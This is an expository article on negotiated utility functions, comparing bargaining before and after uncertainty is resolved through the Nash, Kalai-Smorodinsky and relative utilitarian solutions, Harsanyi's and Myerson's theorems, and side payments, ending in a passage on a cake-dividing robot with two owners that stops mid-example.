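# Ex-ante agreement and ex-post reconsideration in negotiated utility functions

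## What is a negotiated utility function?

A negotiated utility function is a single objective that several parties with different goals agree on, so that one agent can act for all of them. It is usually a weighted sum of the parties' own utility functions, with weights set by the agreement. Each party's utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much that party likes it. The merged agent is whoever acts to maximize the weighted sum, such as a trustee for two heirs or the board of a joint venture.

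The subject lies between bargaining theory, which studies what terms rational parties would accept, and welfare economics, which studies how to rank outcomes that are good for some people and bad for others. Timing matters a great deal in both fields because parties often agree before they know the facts, and the facts may later favour one party so heavily that the other wishes it had waited.

### The coin example

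A and B are about to see a fair coin tossed. If it lands heads, they can choose (10, 0), where A gets a utility of 10 and B gets 0, or (0, 2), or any lottery between the two. If it lands tails, they can choose (2, 0), (0, 10), or any lottery between those. If they fail to agree, both get 0. Should they agree on what to choose before the toss or after it?

A deal made before the coin toss can give each party its large prize when the coin allows it, which benefits both in expectation. But once the coin lands, the agreement gives one of them nothing.

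Decision theorists value a prospect before its outcome is known by its expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) imagined a Mr. Smith who knows that a coin toss will decide whether he gets a Buick or a Cadillac. If Smith's preferences among such prospects meet a few consistency conditions, such as that he can rank any two and that his ranking is transitive, then some utility function makes the utility of the toss the average of the utilities of the two cars. The numbers are partly arbitrary, because multiplying them all by a positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, gives numbers that describe the same preferences.

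The probabilities come from a party's prior, the probabilities it holds before the evidence arrives. A and B share a prior of one half for heads, but parties with different priors could value the same deal quite differently.

A policy is a plan that says what to do after each possible observation. Leaving lotteries aside, A and B have four policies on which they could agree:

| After heads | After tails | A's expected utility | B's expected utility |
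| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (10, 0) | (2, 0) | 6 | 0 |
| (10, 0) | (0, 10) | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 2) | (0, 10) | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 2) | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 |

An outcome is Pareto optimal if no available alternative makes one party better off without making another worse off. Whether an outcome or policy meets this standard can depend on when it is judged and by whose beliefs. After heads, (0, 2) is Pareto optimal, since any move towards (10, 0) makes B worse off. After tails, (2, 0) is Pareto optimal for the same reason. But the policy that combines these two outcomes, at the bottom of the table, is not Pareto optimal when judged before the toss by the shared prior, because it gives each party an expected utility of 1 and another policy gives each of them 5.

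The disagreement point is what each party gets if there is no agreement, here (0, 0) whether the coin lands heads or tails. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that an agreement needs everyone's consent, while any one party can cause disagreement alone. So nobody has reason to sign a deal that gives them less than they would get without one. After heads, (10, 0) gives B exactly what B would get without a deal.

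An agent is dynamically consistent if, after an observation, it still prefers what its earlier plan prescribed for that observation. Suppose A and B adopt the policy worth 5 to each, and the coin lands heads. A merged agent that maximises the unweighted sum of the two utilities is dynamically consistent here, because 10 is more than 2 both before and after the toss. B is not, because he would now rather have (0, 2), or any lottery with some chance of it. His tastes have not changed, but he accepted 0 after heads in exchange for 10 after tails, which he can no longer get.

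### Two bargaining solutions

If A and B wait for the toss, they face an ordinary bargaining problem, which consists of the pairs of utilities they could reach and the disagreement point. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one of those pairs. Nash's own rule is to maximise the product of the parties' gains. Write x for the utilities they agree on and d for the disagreement point; the Nash solution is the feasible x, no worse than d for either party, that maximises

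(x_A − d_A) × (x_B − d_B).

After heads, a lottery that yields (10, 0) with probability p and (0, 2) otherwise is worth 10p to A and 2(1 − p) to B. The product of these values is 20p(1 − p), which peaks at p = ½, so the Nash solution is (5, 1). By symmetry, it is (1, 5) after tails. Under the bargain after heads, A and B toss another coin to decide who gets anything. Nash remarked that in such cases a "fair bargain" might be an agreement to let a chance device decide who gains.

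Nash derived the rule from four conditions. The outcome must be Pareto optimal. Parties in symmetric positions must get the same. A change in the scale of someone's utility must not change what the parties actually do. And if some options disappear but the chosen one remains, the parties must stick with it. Many theorists found this last condition doubtful, and Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, reached a different solution from different axioms. In place of the disputed condition they required that new options should never hurt a party so long as they leave the other side's best possible payoff where it was. Write a for the most each party could get from any agreement that leaves nobody below the disagreement point. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the highest feasible x at which

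(x_A − d_A) / (a_A − d_A) = (x_B − d_B) / (a_B − d_B).

Each party gets the same fraction of its greatest possible gain. After heads, those gains are 10 and 2, and the parties can each get half, so the result is again (5, 1).

The two rules can give different results. Kıbrıs gives the example of a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over a tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will impose on imports from the Union. If the Union's utility is 1 − t and the risk-averse candidate's is √t, the Nash solution sets the tariff at one third, with utilities of about 0.67 and 0.58. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution sets it at 0.38 and gives each side 0.62. In the coin example, the two rules give the same result, whether the parties bargain after the toss or bargain over whole policies before it, so any difference between early and late bargaining comes from the timing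 and not from the choice of rule.

### Harsanyi's two results

Neither bargaining rule uses a weighted sum. The economist John Harsanyi made the classic case for using one in two separate arguments in the 1950s.

Harsanyi's impartial observer, introduced in 1953, imagines that she has an equal chance of being any member of society. Harsanyi (1955) specified in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that she must take on each person's tastes as well as their circumstances, and judge each position as its occupant would. If she also obeys expected utility theory, she ranks social arrangements by the average utility of the members. In the coin example, if the two utility scales are comparable, she would favour the policy worth 5 to each, since no other policy in the table averages more than 3. But she can average the utilities only if she can already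 say whether a utility of 10 for A is as good as a utility of 10 for B.

The aggregation theorem of 1955 asks nobody to imagine being anybody else. It concerns a group that has to rank prospects as a group. Karni and Weymark (2024) give the premises compactly: every individual's preferences, and the group's, satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and a Pareto condition connects them. In its weakest form the condition requires the group to be indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. Harsanyi's conclusion, in the notation of Mongin (1994), is that the group's utility must have the form

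u = Σ aᵢuᵢ + b,

where uᵢ is the utility of person i, aᵢ is that person's weight and b is a constant that makes no difference to any choice.

If two prospects give each party the same expected utility as the other prospect would, both parties are indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The group's utility can therefore depend only on the pair (u_A, u_B). A coin toss between two prospects averages A's utility and B's utility, and because the group also obeys expected utility theory, it averages the group's utility as well. A function that preserves averages in this way is a weighted sum plus a constant. A product of utilities, such as Nash's, does not preserve averages. The average of (10, 0) and (0, 2) is (5, 1), which has a product of 5, while the two original pairs each have a product of zero.

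Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark (2008), in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, add that the weights are guaranteed to be positive only under a stronger Pareto condition, which requires the group to prefer a prospect that some members prefer and none oppose. They also add that the weights are unique, up to a common factor, if for each person there is a pair of prospects about which only that person is not indifferent. The coin example meets this requirement because only A cares about the difference between (10, 0) and (0, 0), and only B cares about the difference between (0, 2) and (0, 0).

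The theorem also needs everyone to use the same probabilities. This condition is met in its original setting, where the prospects are lotteries with stated odds, and it is met for A and B, who have a fair coin. Fleurbaey and colleagues report extensions to uncertainty about the state of the world, for groups whose members all hold the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) regard the limitation as serious because neither of Harsanyi's theorems extends well to the statistician Leonard Savage's framework, which economists treat as canonical and in which probabilities are a person's own degrees of belief.

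The economist Amartya Sen also objected that the utilities in the theorem represent people's choices among lotteries and may not measure how well off anyone is. If a person's well-being were the cube of the utility that represents their choices, the group would be adding up cube roots of well-being, whereas utilitarianism adds up well-being itself. This objection matters a great deal to anyone who wants an ethical theory from Harsanyi, but less to A and B, who need a consistent instruction for a merged agent and don't have to settle how to measure well-being.

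### Why the sum needs a rate of exchange

Dividing all of B's utilities by ten leaves his preferences unchanged, but his options become (0, 0.2) after heads and (0, 1) after tails. A merged agent that adds the two utilities with equal weights will still choose (10, 0) after heads. After tails it will now choose (2, 0), because 2 is more than 1, so B gets nothing either way. To restore the earlier policy, the parties must multiply B's weight by ten. Fleurbaey and colleagues, who credit this point to Sen, give an example in which halving one person's utility requires doubling that person's weight. The Nash solution avoids the problem because dividing B's utility by ten divides every product by ten, so the best option stays the same.

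A weight therefore both converts one party's units into the other's and sets how much each party counts. Preferences alone are not enough to separate these roles, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone fixes the scales of the parties' utility functions.

On the original scales, let A's weight be 1 and B's be w. The merged agent chooses (10, 0) after heads if w is below 5, and (0, 10) after tails if w is above one fifth. For any w between those limits, it follows the policy worth 5 to each, so A and B don't need to agree on an exact w, though few real bargains have such a wide range of acceptable weights.

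Harsanyi's observer sets the rate from her own comparisons of lives, but the aggregation theorem does not determine it. Parties who do not trust anyone's comparisons can instead use a bargaining solution to pick a Pareto optimal point, then find weights for which that point maximizes the weighted sum of their utilities. Such weights always exist because lotteries fill in the gaps between options. At a corner, many different weights work, and on a straight edge, other points may tie with the chosen one.

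### What the parties do not know

People describe agreements of this kind as made behind a veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's phrase, but the ignorance can be of different things. Harsanyi's observer does not know who she will be. A and B know who they are but not how the coin will land, and that uncertainty does not make them impartial. If the coin were loaded to land heads nine times in ten, the policy worth 5 to each would be worth 9 to A and 1 to B, and B could reasonably ask for other terms.

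People can also be uncertain about the state of the world without being uncertain about the game. Two farmers who must choose a crop for a shared field without knowing the summer's weather have a fixed set of options of unknown value. The coin changes the options themselves, so A and B do not know which bargaining problem they will face. The mathematics is the same if one treats the coin as a state of the world and whole policies as the options, as the table does. In practice, however, farmers who wait for the weather miss the planting season, whereas A and B can wait for the coin and still strike a bargain, on terms that one of them may much prefer.

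Even ignorance about identity can take several forms. Dégremont and Endriss (2011), in *Distributed Negotiation under Uncertainty as a Foundation for Theories of Social Welfare*, modelled negotiators who trade goods in the belief that a lottery will afterwards reshuffle their bundles of goods, their tastes, both together as whole identities, or both independently. When the lottery reshuffles whole identities, negotiators who maximise expected value reach the allocation with the greatest total value, much as Harsanyi argued. Those who care only about the worst case reach the allocation that is best for the worst-off person, which is closer to Rawls. When the lottery reshuffles only the bundles, the link to social welfare mostly disappears, because nobody has a reason to pass a good to the person who would get the most from it.

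### Ex ante, interim and ex post

A judgment is ex ante if it rests on what the parties believed when they made the agreement, and ex post if it comes after the relevant uncertainty is gone. The interim stage is between the two, when each party knows its own private information but not the other's.

Suppose A secretly looks at the coin before agreeing to the policy that was worth 5 to each party. If she saw heads, the policy now pays her 10 for certain, while open bargaining on the Nash terms would give her 5. If she saw tails, the policy pays her nothing and open bargaining pays 1. She will therefore press for the policy only after heads, when it leaves B with nothing. A careful B will refuse, and they lose a deal that both would have welcomed before she looked. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, studied how private information interacts with the timing of commitment.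 Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compared six concepts of efficiency, which differ in when one evaluates welfare and whether one allows for people's incentives. They also gave an example in which everyone votes down a rule that is efficient once one allows for incentives.

Timing also matters when outsiders judge a policy. Mongin and Pivato note that respecting unanimous preferences can mean respecting what people wanted before the uncertainty was resolved or what they want afterwards. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, connected the timing of a welfare judgment with the choice between utilitarian and egalitarian rules. Someone judging the policy worth 5 to each would see equal shares ex ante, but 10 for one person and 0 for the other ex post, whichever way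 the coin falls.

Suppose A and B signed early and the coin has come up heads. This raises three questions. The first is whether the merged agent should keep maximising the function it was given or let the news change the weights. The second is what B has reason to do. He might keep to the deal because he promised, because A could punish him or because they will meet again, but he might find that none of these applies. The third is whether an outside judge, who has no stake in the ten or the two, should approve of a bargain that both parties entered freely and one now regrets. The answers can differ, since the merged agent could be right to give A the ten even if B would be rational to stop it, and the judge could side with either of them.

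## What is lost by bargaining after the facts are known?

If A and B wait for the toss, both bargaining rules give them (5, 1) after heads and (1, 5) after tails, so each has an expected utility of ½ × 5 + ½ × 1 = 3. Agreeing before the toss to maximise the unweighted sum gives each an expected utility of 5. Each party therefore loses 2 by waiting, or 40 per cent of what they could have had.

Bargaining after the toss wastes utility because the party that concedes gives up more than the other gains. After heads, A gives up 5 in expectation so that B can have 1, and after tails B does the same for A. Before the toss, both would agree to drop these two concessions, since each would then gain 5 if the coin fell in their favor and lose 1 if it didn't.

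If the large prize is L and the small one is s, early agreement is worth L/2 to each party and late bargaining is worth (L + s)/4, so each party loses (L − s)/4 by waiting. The loss is zero if the prizes are equal and close to half the value of early agreement if the small prize is trivial.

In an extreme case, two players can share a few euros as (1, 3), (2, 2) or (3, 1), and one of them will also have the option of taking an aircraft carrier, which would leave the other with nothing. They don't yet know which of them it will be. If they wait to find out before bargaining, both bargaining rules give the lucky player roughly a 50% chance of the carrier and otherwise give the other player €3. Before they find out, each player therefore has about a 25% chance of a carrier plus an expected euro or so. They would do far better to agree in advance that whoever is offered the carrier takes it,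 which gives each of them a 50% chance of getting it.

### One weight for every game

Both cases follow from a general result. Suppose the parties will face one of several bargaining games, and both assign probability pⱼ to game j. The utility pairs available in each game form a convex set because the parties can use lotteries. A rule picks one pair (aⱼ, bⱼ) in each game, so its ex-ante expected utility is Σpⱼaⱼ for A and Σpⱼbⱼ for B. Let A's weight be 1 and B's be μ.

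A rule is Pareto optimal ex ante if it maximises U_A + μU_B with the same positive μ in every game. Conversely, every rule that is Pareto optimal ex ante maximises such a sum with one fixed μ, if we include the limiting cases in which one party's utility has no weight.

To prove the first half, suppose some other rule, with picks (cⱼ, dⱼ), were at least as good for both parties ex ante and better for one. Since μ is positive, it would follow that

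Σpⱼ(cⱼ + μdⱼ) > Σpⱼ(aⱼ + μbⱼ).

The left side can be larger only if cⱼ + μdⱼ exceeds aⱼ + μbⱼ in at least one game. The original rule already selects the largest available weighted sum in every game, so no such alternative exists.

Conversely, a rule that is Pareto optimal ex ante must maximise the same weighted sum of utilities in every game. The ex ante utilities of all possible rules, plotted as points, form a convex set because the set for each game is convex. A Pareto optimal rule lies on the upper-right boundary of this set, so there is a straight line through its point with the whole set on or below it. The slope of the line gives a weight μ for which no rule has a higher ex ante value of U_A + μU_B. If the rule fell short of the largest available value of this sum by an amount g in some game k, changing the choice in that game alone would raise the ex ante sum by pₖg, contradicting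 the fact that no rule has a higher value.

In the coin example, a merged agent would accept the lottery with expected utilities (5, 1) after heads only if it were indifferent between (10, 0) and (0, 2), which requires a weight on B's utility of μ = 5. After tails, it would accept the lottery with expected utilities (1, 5) only if μ = ⅕. No single μ supports both outcomes, so bargaining after the coin lands amounts to giving B 25 times as much weight after heads as after tails.

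The theorem also covers several games played in a row, but only if winning one doesn't change what the prizes in another are worth. Two games for €10 each meet this condition if the parties' utilities are linear in such small sums. A game for a left shoe followed by a game for the right shoe does not, because whoever wins the first shoe will care much more about the second. In that case the parties have to treat the series as one large game and maximise the weighted sum over whole plans.

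Repetition also makes the early agreement less risky. Over a hundred independent tosses, A and B would each expect 500 from the early agreement and 300 from bargaining after each toss. A would finish below 300 under the early agreement only if the coin landed heads fewer than 30 times, which has a probability of about one in 60,000.

### What the merged agent does after heads

Under a common prior, a merged agent with a fixed μ values a plan at Σpⱼ(aⱼ + μbⱼ). Each game has its own term in this sum, so the best plan is the best pick in each game. When the coin lands heads, the term for tails drops out and the best pick after heads stays the same, so the agent still takes the 10. Partial evidence, such as a glimpse of the coin that makes heads 70 per cent likely, changes the agent's probabilities but not what it intends to do after heads or after tails.

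An agent told to maximise the Nash product would behave differently. Before the coin toss, it would choose the policy worth 5 to each party, which has a product of 25. If the coin landed heads, that policy would give the parties (10, 0), which has a product of 0. The agent would then switch to the lottery worth (5, 1), which has a product of 5, even though its original policy already accounted for heads.

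In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2023) explains the conflict with the case of an arbitrator who must award one indivisible item to one of two people. Both the Nash rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule require her to toss a coin. If she obeys expected utility theory, she values the toss at the average of the two awards, which can't exceed the value of the better one. She might therefore be indifferent between tossing the coin and awarding the item outright, but she could never strictly prefer the toss.

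So a merged agent with a fixed μ has no incentive to depart from the agreement. It changes its plan after the coin lands heads only if someone re-runs the bargain and gives it new weights. Whether the parties should ever bargain again is a separate question.

### Myerson's timing effect

Myerson asked which social choice rules make the timing of the decision irrelevant. He proved two theorems about rules that pick one utility allocation from each convex set of possible allocations. He also assumed that the sets are comprehensive, meaning roughly that people can always throw utility away.

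Let F(S) be the allocation that the rule picks from the set S. If the parties will face S with probability λ and T otherwise, the set they face before they know which is the average λS + (1 − λ)T. The rule is linear if, for all such sets and probabilities,

F(λS + (1 − λ)T) = λF(S) + (1 − λ)F(T).

A bargaining rule is linear if the parties get the same utilities by deciding early as they can expect if they wait. The Nash rule fails this condition in the coin example, where deciding early gives the parties (5, 5) and waiting gives them an expected (3, 3). Myerson's first theorem is that a linear rule that always picks a Pareto optimal allocation must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum of utilities with fixed weights.

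A utilitarian rule can still break the equation if it chooses carelessly among allocations that tie for the highest sum. In *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions*, Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) showed that, for two people, the linear rules that never pick an allocation both could improve on are exactly the utilitarian rules with "egalitarian tie-breaking".

Myerson's second theorem replaces linearity with a weaker condition, concavity, which requires that no party expect to gain by waiting until the facts are known. If a rule is concave, always Pareto optimal, and unaffected by the removal of options it didn't choose, it must be either utilitarian or egalitarian, where an egalitarian rule equalises the parties' gains on some fixed scale. In the coin example, an egalitarian rule gives each party 5 if applied before the toss, but only 1⅔ if applied after it, whichever way the coin lands.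 Delay therefore reduces the parties' expected gains even more than it does under the Nash rule, although no party ever prefers to delay under an egalitarian rule.

The Nash rule can divide utility differently depending on whether A and B bargain before or after the facts are known. Suppose they will toss a fair coin. After heads, the only possible deal gives 4 units of utility to A and 1 to B. After tails, they can divide 4 units however they like. If they wait for the result, the Nash rule gives (4, 1) after heads and (2, 2) after tails, for an expected utility of 3 for A and 1.5 for B. If they bargain over whole policies before the toss, each expects 2.25, because B gets a larger share after tails to make up for his small share after heads. A would therefore rather wait. The expected total is 4.5 either way, so bargaining early only moves utility from A to B.

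When the late bargain is wasteful, there is always some early agreement that both parties prefer to it, but a bargaining rule may pick a different early agreement. Perles and Maschler designed a rule to avoid this problem in *The super-additive solution for the Nash bargaining game*. They pointed out that the options in a bargaining game often represent expectations about uncertain events, so the set of options changes as time passes, and parties who are free to delay will take this into account. Under their rule, the parties always prefer to agree immediately.

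### Uncertain fallbacks, crops and chips

Parties can also be uncertain about what will happen if they fail to agree, and the Nash rule works better in this case. *Supplement to "Risk Sharing and Strategic Choice"* (Daley and Sadowski, 2025) describes work by Peters and van Damme from 1991 on agreements that parties make while the parameters of their bargaining problem are still uncertain. Peters and van Damme's central condition is that the parties should reach the same agreement if their disagreement point is replaced by a lottery between that point and the original agreement. After heads, for example, A and B start from (0, 0) and settle on (5, 1). If failure to agree would instead leave them with an even chance of (0, 0) or (5, 1), their disagreement point is (2.5, 0.5), and the Nash solution is still (5, 1).

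Daley and Sadowski adapt this condition to a model in which two people make risky choices separately and then bargain over how to share the results. One of their examples shows a loss from late bargaining that doesn't appear in the coin example. Two farmers each have two units of land. One unit of the first farmer's land already has a crop that grows only in a wet season, and one unit of the second farmer's has a crop that grows only in a dry season. Each farmer decides what to plant on the remaining unit. Then, before they know the weather, they bargain over how to share the harvest. A crop planted on r units yields rᶻ in its own weather, with z above 1, so a farmer who specialises by planting both units with the same crop gets more than twice the yield of one unit when the weather suits it.

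Suppose z = 2 and the sharing arrangement never breaks down. If both farmers specialise completely, one harvests 4 and the other nothing, whatever the weather, and an equal split gives each 2. If both plant half their land with each crop, each harvests only 1. But a farmer who specialises would have nothing to fall back on after a season of the wrong weather, and the other farmer can use this to bargain for a larger share. By Daley and Sadowski's conditions, the farmers will specialise in equilibrium only if z is above 2, under both the Nash rule and an egalitarian one. At z = 2 they therefore hedge completely, and each gets 1 instead of 2.

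The harm here comes from choices the farmers make with the later bargain in mind. They could avoid it by agreeing on crops and shares at the same time, though each would have to trust the other to plant the agreed crops.

Nor is it enough for the parties to sign early if the contract copies the bargains they would have struck later. de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2019), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, consider a laptop maker and a chip supplier who must decide how to divide their future profit. Each knows whether its own hardware will be old or new and gives the other an even chance of either. The laptop maker cares only about expected money, but the supplier is averse to risk and has a utility equal to the square root of its payment. If they simply write the Nash solution for each case into the contract, the supplier gets a third of the profit:

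| Components | Chip | Total profit | Supplier's payment under the Nash solution | A better contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | Old | $12m | $4m | $3.5m |
| Old | New | $12m | $4m | $4.5m |
| New | Old | $9m | $3m | $3.5m |
| New | New | $15m | $5m | $4.5m |

A supplier with an old chip faces an even chance of $3m or $4m under the Nash contract. The better contract guarantees it $3.5m, and guarantees $4.5m to a supplier with a new chip. The laptop maker expects $8m under both contracts whichever components it has, so the change costs it nothing. De Clippel and colleagues show that in smooth bargaining problems, a contract that reproduces the Nash solution in every state is inefficient at the interim stage, except in special cases that a small change would upset.

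A generic loss isn't necessarily large. In this example, a supplier with an old chip would give up only about $18,000 to get rid of the risk, and one with a new chip about $14,000. The losses were much bigger in the coin example because the amount one party had to give up to help the other varied so much between states.

### Experts who wait for the data

*Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement* (Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo, 2021) studies experts who, unlike the parties discussed so far, want the same thing but start with different beliefs about how to get it. They must choose a treatment, such as a medical procedure or a public policy, and the status quo stays in place if they can't agree. They can bargain before seeing the data, over a rule that assigns a treatment to each possible dataset, or wait for the data and bargain over the treatment itself.

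The main example has two new treatments and two possible states of the world. Each treatment improves on the status quo by α in its own state and does harm β in the other, where β is larger than α. The first expert thinks the first state is 80 per cent likely to be the true one, and the second expert thinks the same of the second state. If α is 1 and β is 2, each expects a gain of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 from the treatment they favour and a loss of 1.4 from the other. The experts then see one observation, which points to the true state with a probability of 80 per cent.

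Suppose the observation points to the first state. The first expert is now about 94 per cent sure of that state and wants the first treatment. The second expert has moved from 20 per cent to 50 per cent. At even odds, either treatment has an expected value of ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −0.5, so he refuses both. They keep the status quo and gain nothing. If the observation points to the second state, the experts' roles are swapped and they again gain nothing.

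If the experts had bargained first, they would have agreed to follow the observation. This gives the right treatment 80 per cent of the time and the wrong one otherwise, for an average gain of 0.4 in either state. That figure doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, so the experts do worse by waiting, whichever of them is right. Statisticians call a procedure like waiting inadmissible, meaning that another procedure does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

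More generally, the experts who bargained first will adopt the first treatment once the evidence favours its state by more than β/α, which is 2 to 1 here. Those who waited must also overcome the sceptic's prior odds of 4 to 1, so they need evidence of more than 8 to 1. A single observation provides 4 to 1, and two that agree provide 16 to 1. The average gains for the first few sample sizes are as follows:

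| Observations | Agreeing on a procedure first | Bargaining after the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

With two observations, the experts lose nothing by waiting to see the data before they bargain, because they learn nothing from a split sample and are both convinced if the observations agree. With three, experts who wait act only if all three observations agree, and they do worse than with two despite having more evidence. As the sample grows, the gain from a good procedure approaches the maximum of 1. Open-minded experts who wait will also be persuaded eventually, but those who are certain of their starting views will keep the status quo forever.

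Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo prove that the problem extends beyond this example. With two states and any number of experts, bargaining after the data by the Nash rule is always inadmissible if some experts disagree, the data are informative and the set of available results has a smooth, curved boundary. The late bargain also underreacts to evidence. They explain this by showing that the Nash rule makes the same choice as a single planner who averages the experts' beliefs, weighting each expert in inverse proportion to the gain that expert expects. In a late bargain, the planner gives a lot of weight to the expert least convinced by the evidence. In an early bargain, the weights shift towards the experts who had considered the observed data more likely.

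The result is narrower when there are more than two states. If two experts in a smooth problem disagree enough about how likely the various datasets were, late bargaining is inefficient by their own prior beliefs.

Early agreement is difficult in practice because it has to cover every dataset that might turn up, and the experts have to reject every later attempt to renegotiate. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo accept that this is often unrealistic and treat early bargaining as an ideal. But it is sometimes achievable. Journals and public agencies increasingly hold researchers to analysis plans written before the data arrive, which are agreements of the same kind.

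### Who sets the weight?

Under the theorem, the parties should fix μ and not change it later, but the theorem doesn't specify which value to fix. A will want a low μ and B a high one, and they have to choose it in a single bargain of the kind the theorem was supposed to improve on.

In the original coin example the difficulty hardly shows, because any μ between ⅕ and 5 leads to the same policy. It is more serious if the coin lands heads nine times in ten. One more rule is useful here. The relative utilitarian solution rescales each party's utility so that disagreement counts as 0 and the party's best possible result counts as 1, and then maximises the sum. With the loaded coin, the rules give:

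| Method | A's expected utility | B's expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait, then use Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Nash before the toss | 7 | 1.4 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky before the toss | 5.55 | 1.69 |
| Relative utilitarian before the toss | 9 | 1 |

All three early agreements are Pareto optimal ex ante and have a higher total than waiting. But the Nash rule gives A all of the improvement, and the relative utilitarian rule leaves B worse off than waiting would. B could reasonably hold out for the Kalai-Smorodinsky terms or better.

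The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky agreements both correspond to μ = 5, at which the merged agent is indifferent between (10, 0) and (0, 2) after heads. The weighted sum doesn't determine which it chooses, so A and B must also specify the odds of a lottery between the two. After heads, B gets his prize with a probability of 2/9 (about 22 per cent) under the Nash agreement and about 38 per cent under the Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement.

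The relative utilitarian rule has some support as a general answer. *Timing Effect in Bargaining and Ex Ante Efficiency of the Relative Utilitarian Solution* (Baris, 2018) derives it by keeping three of Nash's four conditions and replacing the disputed one, independence of irrelevant alternatives, with a weak form of linearity. The paper notes that the rule, unlike the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, is efficient ex ante when the parties treat their problem as a lottery over future bargaining problems. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* (Pivato) argues that, given suitable assumptions about the problems people will face, no other rule that ignores the scale of their utilities offers each person a higher expected utility.

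But the parties must rescale only once. If A and B wait until the fair coin has landed heads and then rescale, A's 10 and B's 2 both count as 1, so the rule produces a tie. If they break the tie with another coin toss, they are back to an expected 3 each.

So the parties have to bargain over μ, but only once, because they can then use the same weight in every game. If they bargained again in each game, they would usually agree on a different weight each time, which would waste utility.

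Another objection is that a weighted sum tends to give one side everything. If A and B are dividing a kilogram of gold and each one's utility is proportional to their share, the sum is highest when one of them gets all the gold, unless the weights balance exactly. A tiny change in μ can move the whole kilogram from A to B.

Much of this comes from the assumption of linear utility. If each party's utility is the square root of their share, the weighted sum is highest when A gets 1/(1 + μ²), so raising μ from 1 to 1.01 lowers her share by only about half a percentage point. People who value each additional gram less than the last will usually get a division somewhere in the middle. Where utilities really are linear, they already reflect the parties' attitudes to risk, so each party values an even chance of all the gold exactly as much as half of it. Lopsided results are also common in practice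 when a third party decides. Peitler cites the American Arbitration Association's statement that its arbitrators find clearly for one side in more than 94.5 per cent of cases.

That defence works only if both parties have a decent chance of being on the winning side. Suppose everyone's utility is linear and a rule gives the larger weight to whoever brings more to a common pool, so that person gets the whole pool. Someone who brings 10 is equally likely to meet a partner with 11 or a partner with 1. She gets nothing in the first case and 11 in the second, an average of 5.5, so she would do better to keep her 10. The rule could even give her a reason to turn down a gift that made both parties richer, if it would make her partner richer than her. The parties can prevent this by choosing the policy before the weights, provided the policy gives everyone at least their disagreement utility ex ante.

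### How far side payments help

So far, A and B have been unable to compensate each other. Suppose they can now also pay each other in a currency, each unit of which is worth one unit of utility to either of them. After heads, A can take the 10 and pay B any part of it, so they can reach any division of 10. Both bargaining rules then give (5, 5), and the same holds after tails, so A and B no longer lose anything by waiting to bargain.

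A doesn't need to be able to pay that much. If she can pay at most 1 unit, the Nash solution after heads is (9, 1), because she gives up much less by paying B directly than by gambling her large prize. The solution after tails is (1, 9), and each party again expects 5. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, she needs to be able to pay about 1.67. A small amount of money can therefore remove all the waste, though the parties face more risk than they would with larger payments.

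The post *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* gives the example of two people, Alice and Bob, dividing 100 tokens. Alice can exchange each token for a cent, and Bob can exchange each for $10 million. Under both bargaining rules, they take 50 tokens each, which leaves Alice with 50 cents and Bob with $500 million. They would do better if Bob took every token and paid Alice out of his billion dollars. If Alice and Bob both value money linearly and have enough of it to pay for any change in the division, both rules lead them to maximise the total and split it equally.

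In such cases money also resolves much of the argument over μ, since the parties' willingness to pay sets a rate of exchange between their utilities, but it doesn't settle what is fair. One commenter on the post doubted that Alice should get half of a billion dollars when she could have made at most a dollar from the tokens on her own. The reply was that the billion depends equally on both signatures, and that if Bob had spent money to get his better exchange rate, he should recover his costs before they split the rest.

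The condition that both parties value money linearly is also demanding. If B is poor and A is rich, a pound means more to B than to A, and the rate at which they would trade will shift as money changes hands. Some parties also have no means of compensating each other. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo's experts share the results of whatever treatment they choose, as a public good, and have no private good to offer a colleague for giving way. They can still gain by agreeing on a procedure in advance, because each expects the data to support their own view.

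## What if the parties disagreed about the facts?

A and B both gave heads a probability of one half, and the argument for using the same weight μ in every game depended on that shared prior. If the parties have different priors, an agreement that is Pareto optimal by their own beliefs will give more weight to whoever predicted the facts better, once those facts are known.

### The cake example

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) give the example of Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake, 30 from all of it and 0 from none. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. Each knows what the other thinks, but neither has changed their mind.

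Alice and Bob could tell the robot to cut the cake in half, which is worth 20 to each of them. Or they could tell it to give the whole cake, worth 30, to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Each is 90% sure of winning this bet, so each values it at 0.9 × 30 = 27 and prefers it to the even split.

Suppose the robot looks at the cake and then maximises a weighted sum of the two utilities, with a fixed weight of r on Alice's and 1 − r on Bob's. Giving everything to Alice scores 30r, giving everything to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and cutting the cake scores 20. The colour makes no difference to any of these scores, so the robot does the same thing whether the cake is red or green:

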